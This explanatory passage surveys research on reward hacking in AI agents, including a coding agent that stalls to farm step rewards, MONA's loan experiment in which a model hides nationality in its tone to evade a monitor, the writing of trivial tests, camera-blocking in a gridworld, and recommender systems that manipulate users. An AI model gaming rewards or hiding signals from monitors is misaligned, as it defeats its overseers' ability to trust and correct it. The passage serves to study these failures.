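The agent was a small language model with 3 billion parameters, and it had up to 15 turns per task. At the end it received a reward of 10 for a fix that passed the project's tests, 0 for one that failed, −1 for submitting without changing anything, and −2 for never submitting. The model almost never produced a working fix, so the final reward gave it little to learn from. The researchers therefore added small rewards for each turn: 0.1 for a correctly formatted command, 0.1 if the command ran without an error, and 0.1 or 0.2 depending on which tool it used.

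With these small rewards, an agent that runs harmless searches for all 15 turns and never submits collects 15 × 0.4 − 2, or 4 points. One that makes an honest attempt in five turns and submits a fix that fails gets only 2. A working fix would earn at least 10, but the model produced one in about 1 task in 500, so this possibility adds only about 0.02 to the expected total.

When the researchers added all the rewards together, the share of tasks in which the agent submitted anything fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps, while its total reward kept rising. In many attempts it ran the same text-search command until it ran out of turns. Stalling earned more over the whole task, so short-sightedness was not the cause. The step rewards were a proxy for success, like material in chess, and they failed in much the same way as the composite reward for electricity grids, which did worse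 than a reward for survival alone.

To fix this, Sun and colleagues use gated reward accumulation, which counts the step rewards only if the final result reaches a threshold. In the main version, the agent has to submit an actual change to the code. Stalling then scores −2, while the honest five-turn attempt that fails still scores 2. After 75 training steps, the agent submitted something in 93.8% of tasks.

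That figure overstates how well the method worked. The agent changed the code before submitting in only 22.4% of tasks, so most of its submissions were empty, and an empty submission loses 1 point instead of 2. By step 100, the share with any change had fallen to 17.2%, below the 19.6% from before reinforcement learning began. The gate also still rewards wasting time, since a failed fix earns 6 points if the agent takes all 15 turns. Gating prevented the collapse, but the share of tasks the agent solved stayed at 0.2%.

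The step rewards were still somewhat useful. The agent took longer to learn to submit when only a working fix would open the gate than when the gate was looser.

### Treating means as ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a small error in the reward can produce this kind of failure. Its example has three states. In the common state nothing happens, except that at each step the agent has a small chance ε of moving to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step. From there it can stay, or go to the goal, collect a large reward M and return to the common state.

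With ε at 0.01 and M at 100, a workshop waits 100 days on average for an order, works on it for a day using 1 in materials, and receives 100 the next day. It earns 99 every 102 days, or 0.97 a day, which is the best it can do. Suppose the reward designer tries to encourage work on orders by scoring each working day as 5 instead of −1. Filling orders promptly then scores 105 per cycle, or 1.03 a day, but working on the first order forever scores 5 a day. An agent that maximises the long-run score never finishes the order, and the workshop loses 1 a day, the worst result possible.

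Marklund and colleagues describe such a reward as a mixture of the true reward r and the value function V:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) r + βV

They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the agent gets stuck in the intermediate state if M is large enough and ε is small enough. In the workshop, a β of about 2% is sufficient for this to happen.

The value of a state already includes the rewards that tend to follow it. An agent that adds up values over many days therefore counts the same future payment again for each day it delays that payment. An agent that used value only to choose its next step would not make this mistake, because a finished order has a higher value than an unfinished one.

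This confusion can arise when a program learns its reward from people's choices, as language models often do. People comparing two short stretches of behaviour consider where each is heading, but the standard method assumes they count only what each has already achieved. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps in this way, the method learns the value function and treats it as the reward. They cite an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

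They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If it earns reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, it may never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient stops coming. The proof covers only the three-state example, and the researchers expect real learned rewards to be messier than an exact mixture. They think the danger is greatest where the agent can't return to the goal often but can easily stay at an intermediate step.

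### Looking one step ahead on purpose

Training only on the final result, without step rewards, would also be unsafe if the designers measured that result badly. The agent could learn a plan that scores well but that nobody wanted. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking when the plan needs at least two steps that would not have earned the reward separately. It is hard to catch because each step can look harmless and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one.

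Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), changes what the agent maximises. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action a with the largest

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps. MONA chooses the action with the largest

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer can be a person, another model or a research team, but must give this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. Later rewards never affect the training of earlier steps, so the agent gains nothing by preparing a trick that pays off later.

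This is per-step optimisation in which the reward for each step reflects that step's predicted later consequences. The plant's accountant did the same by charging the expected cost of a failure to the day that caused it.

### Three experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, each with a loophole they built in. Two of the settings used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on tasks with two steps. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also trained the first.

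In the programming task, the model earned reward first for writing correct test cases for a problem, and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, often all with the same answer. If every test of a prime-number checker uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" passes them all. Over ten training runs, the ordinarily trained model earned more measured reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

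In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

The ordinary model soon scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model was passing the information through its tone. Given identical finances, it described a Welsh applicant favourably but expressed doubts about an English one. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's score did not change and was roughly the best possible without the forbidden information.

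In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward. The model still hid nationality, even though it earned more for mentioning it. The researchers suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but not that the monitor's penalty caused them.

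The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid with two boxes, where the agent should push only one into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can drop both and collect the reward twice. An agent that looked far enough ahead learned to do this, while a fully short-sighted agent trained with good approval feedback did not.

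### Where the approval comes from

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the right behaviour in advance. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to this approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but if the horizon was too long, it blocked the camera. They still found horizons that worked well at high levels of noise, though a designer who didn't already know that the agent could block the camera would have trouble finding them.

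In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple models estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to the intended behaviour and to the camera trick, and the difference between the two served as approval. The table compares his best run with figures he took from Farquhar and colleagues' released data.

| Training | Camera trick | Intended behaviour |
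|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row means little because Heath's agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and failed at the task most of the time. As he points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the trick back.

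Approval based on results is the more serious problem. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each rewritten application by showing it to a frozen copy of the model and checking the decision. The agent being trained had no future self to cooperate with, but it learned to write in a tone that swayed the frozen copy, and the hidden signal returned. They conclude that approval has to depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. In the extreme case, an overseer who waits for the final result and passes the credit back to every step is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

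MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge, but this gets harder as agents become more capable.

### The dispute over short horizons

Much of the case for short-horizon training is that it makes an agent less likely to exploit a mistake in the reward. Suppose a loophole gives a reward of 100 to an agent that takes ten strange steps, each with a penalty of 1. Ordinary training favours this plan because its net reward is 90. With MONA, the agent has a reason to take a strange step only if the overseer approves of it. If the overseer has a 10% chance of wrongly approving each step, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of approving all ten is one in ten billion.

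But mistakes often share a cause. An overseer who misunderstands what the steps are for may approve all of them, and then the chance is closer to 10%. The chance therefore depends heavily on how independent the overseer's errors are, which the MONA experiments don't measure. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look better than it is.

Critics add that the two kinds of training are equivalent in principle. For any approval function A, long-run training on the reward

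A(s, a) − γ max_b A(s′, b)

has the same best policy as short-sighted training on A. An agent that predicts approval well may also have to think through the distant consequences of its actions, so short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted thinking. Supporters can accept both points, because their claim is about the errors people tend to make. Someone who rewards an agent for profit may forget to forbid fraud, but would probably object on seeing the agent start to commit it.

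The loss in performance is a harder objection to answer. AlphaZero needed only the rules of chess, because the results of its games showed which moves worked. An overseer who had to approve every move would need to understand why it was good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would probably never have found "Move 37" by the Go program AlphaGo, which top players at first took for a blunder. They still expect MONA agents to be able to surpass humans, because judging a plan is easier than inventing one. Similarly, the mentor could recognise the reactor's shutdown code but not work it out.

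Approval has a clear advantage for rare disasters. The plant's owner would need years of hard running to be fairly sure of seeing a failure, but an overseer who has read the records of other plants can mark hard running down by 5 on the first day. But an overseer who believes such failures never happen won't mark it down, and the agent can't correct this belief from experience, because MONA deliberately keeps results out of the approval.

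Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems, which they thought developers could monitor and correct. They make an exception where even a low rate of disguised failures would be intolerable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. They warn that training against a weak monitor is like using a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

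### Greedy choices that add up to a long-run plan

A system can also optimise for the long run without anybody having intended it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) shows this with recommender systems such as YouTube's, which in 2016 chose videos by the predicted watch time for the whole session. The system predicts Q(s, a), the session's watch time if it shows video a to a user in state s, and picks the video with the highest prediction. Its choices therefore take the rest of the session into account, although it looks short-sighted because it never plans a sequence of videos.

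Suppose the system shows two videos per session. A calm viewer watches a tutorial for 10 minutes and an angry rant for 4. The rant leaves the viewer agitated, and an agitated viewer will watch another rant for 30 minutes but a tutorial for only 2. At first the system shows tutorials, apart from a few random choices.

1. In the first batch of data, sessions that open with a tutorial last 20 minutes and those that open with a rant usually last 6. After an opening rant, however, a second rant holds the viewer for 30 minutes and a tutorial for 2. The retrained system still opens with a tutorial, but it now follows any rant with another.
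2. In the next batch, the few sessions that open with a rant last 34 minutes. The system retrains and begins to open with rants.

The system has learned to agitate viewers first and benefit from it later, although it only ever picked the video with the highest prediction. Each retraining estimates the long-run value of the current policy, and each greedy choice improves on that policy. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the estimates are accurate enough, repeating these two steps leads to the same policy as reinforcement learning. The system therefore effectively optimises over the longest horizon its predictions cover. In MONA's terms, watch time is approval that depends on results.

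The match is less close in practice because good predictions are hard to get, users change, and real systems filter and reorder their recommendations for variety. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how much these factors weaken the effect.

They also show that shortening the horizon does not reliably stop a system from manipulating people. In one example, a system can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. The first attempt scores −100 because the user dislikes it, and each later one scores 100 because by then the user approves. The total is positive only if the system looks at least three steps ahead, so a shorter horizon prevents this manipulation. But a shorter horizon favours clickbait, which wins a click now and loses the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, but a system that looks further ahead might also learn to make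 users addicted because that increases its long-run reward.

### Whether to ban long-term planners

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) take the case against long horizons furthest in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, a policy article in *Science*. They argue that an agent that plans over long periods far better than people do has a strong incentive to remove people's control over it if they can withhold its reward. Testing is unlikely to reveal this, because a sufficiently capable agent could behave well during the test. They propose that governments ban the building of such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

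The recommender example suggests that a ban on long horizons would be hard to apply. The rule for choosing videos looks short-sighted on its own, so a regulator would also have to examine the predicted quantities and the retraining. A ban would also not prevent single-step harms such as clickbait. And it would rule out some valuable long tasks. How much would be lost depends on how much of that work a method like MONA could do instead, and the experiments so far, on two-step tasks and a small grid, are too simple to settle that.

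The first two objections don't affect the argument about testing. If a dangerous agent can pass every test, a long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of safety, just as KataGo's record in ordinary games was.

### Training on the worst responses

Other researchers keep the ordinary reward but give more weight to bad outcomes. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies CVaR to language models, so that training concentrates on the lowest-scoring responses. In an ordinary average, many harmless responses can outweigh a rare, very harmful one.

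Some uses of a model, such as medical advice, call for more caution than others, such as creative writing. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained a single model with an adjustable setting α, which determines what share of its responses, starting from the worst, counts in training. The method uses the search over averages from the hedging section, with a second network that learns to predict the cut-off for each prompt. α varies at random during training, so the user can choose it afterwards. Liu and colleagues report that the model performed about as well as separate models trained for each setting. Building α into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than stating it in the prompt.

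A small α makes bad samples scarce again. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) addresses this by sampling low-scoring responses more often, much as the telecommunications simulator produced extra failures.

Liu and colleagues' method deals with single responses, but an agent can do harm through a series of commands that each look acceptable. The method also relies on the score to identify bad outcomes. The easy tests in the programming task and the coded summaries in the loan task both earned high scores, so training on the lowest-scoring outcomes would not have discouraged either behaviour.
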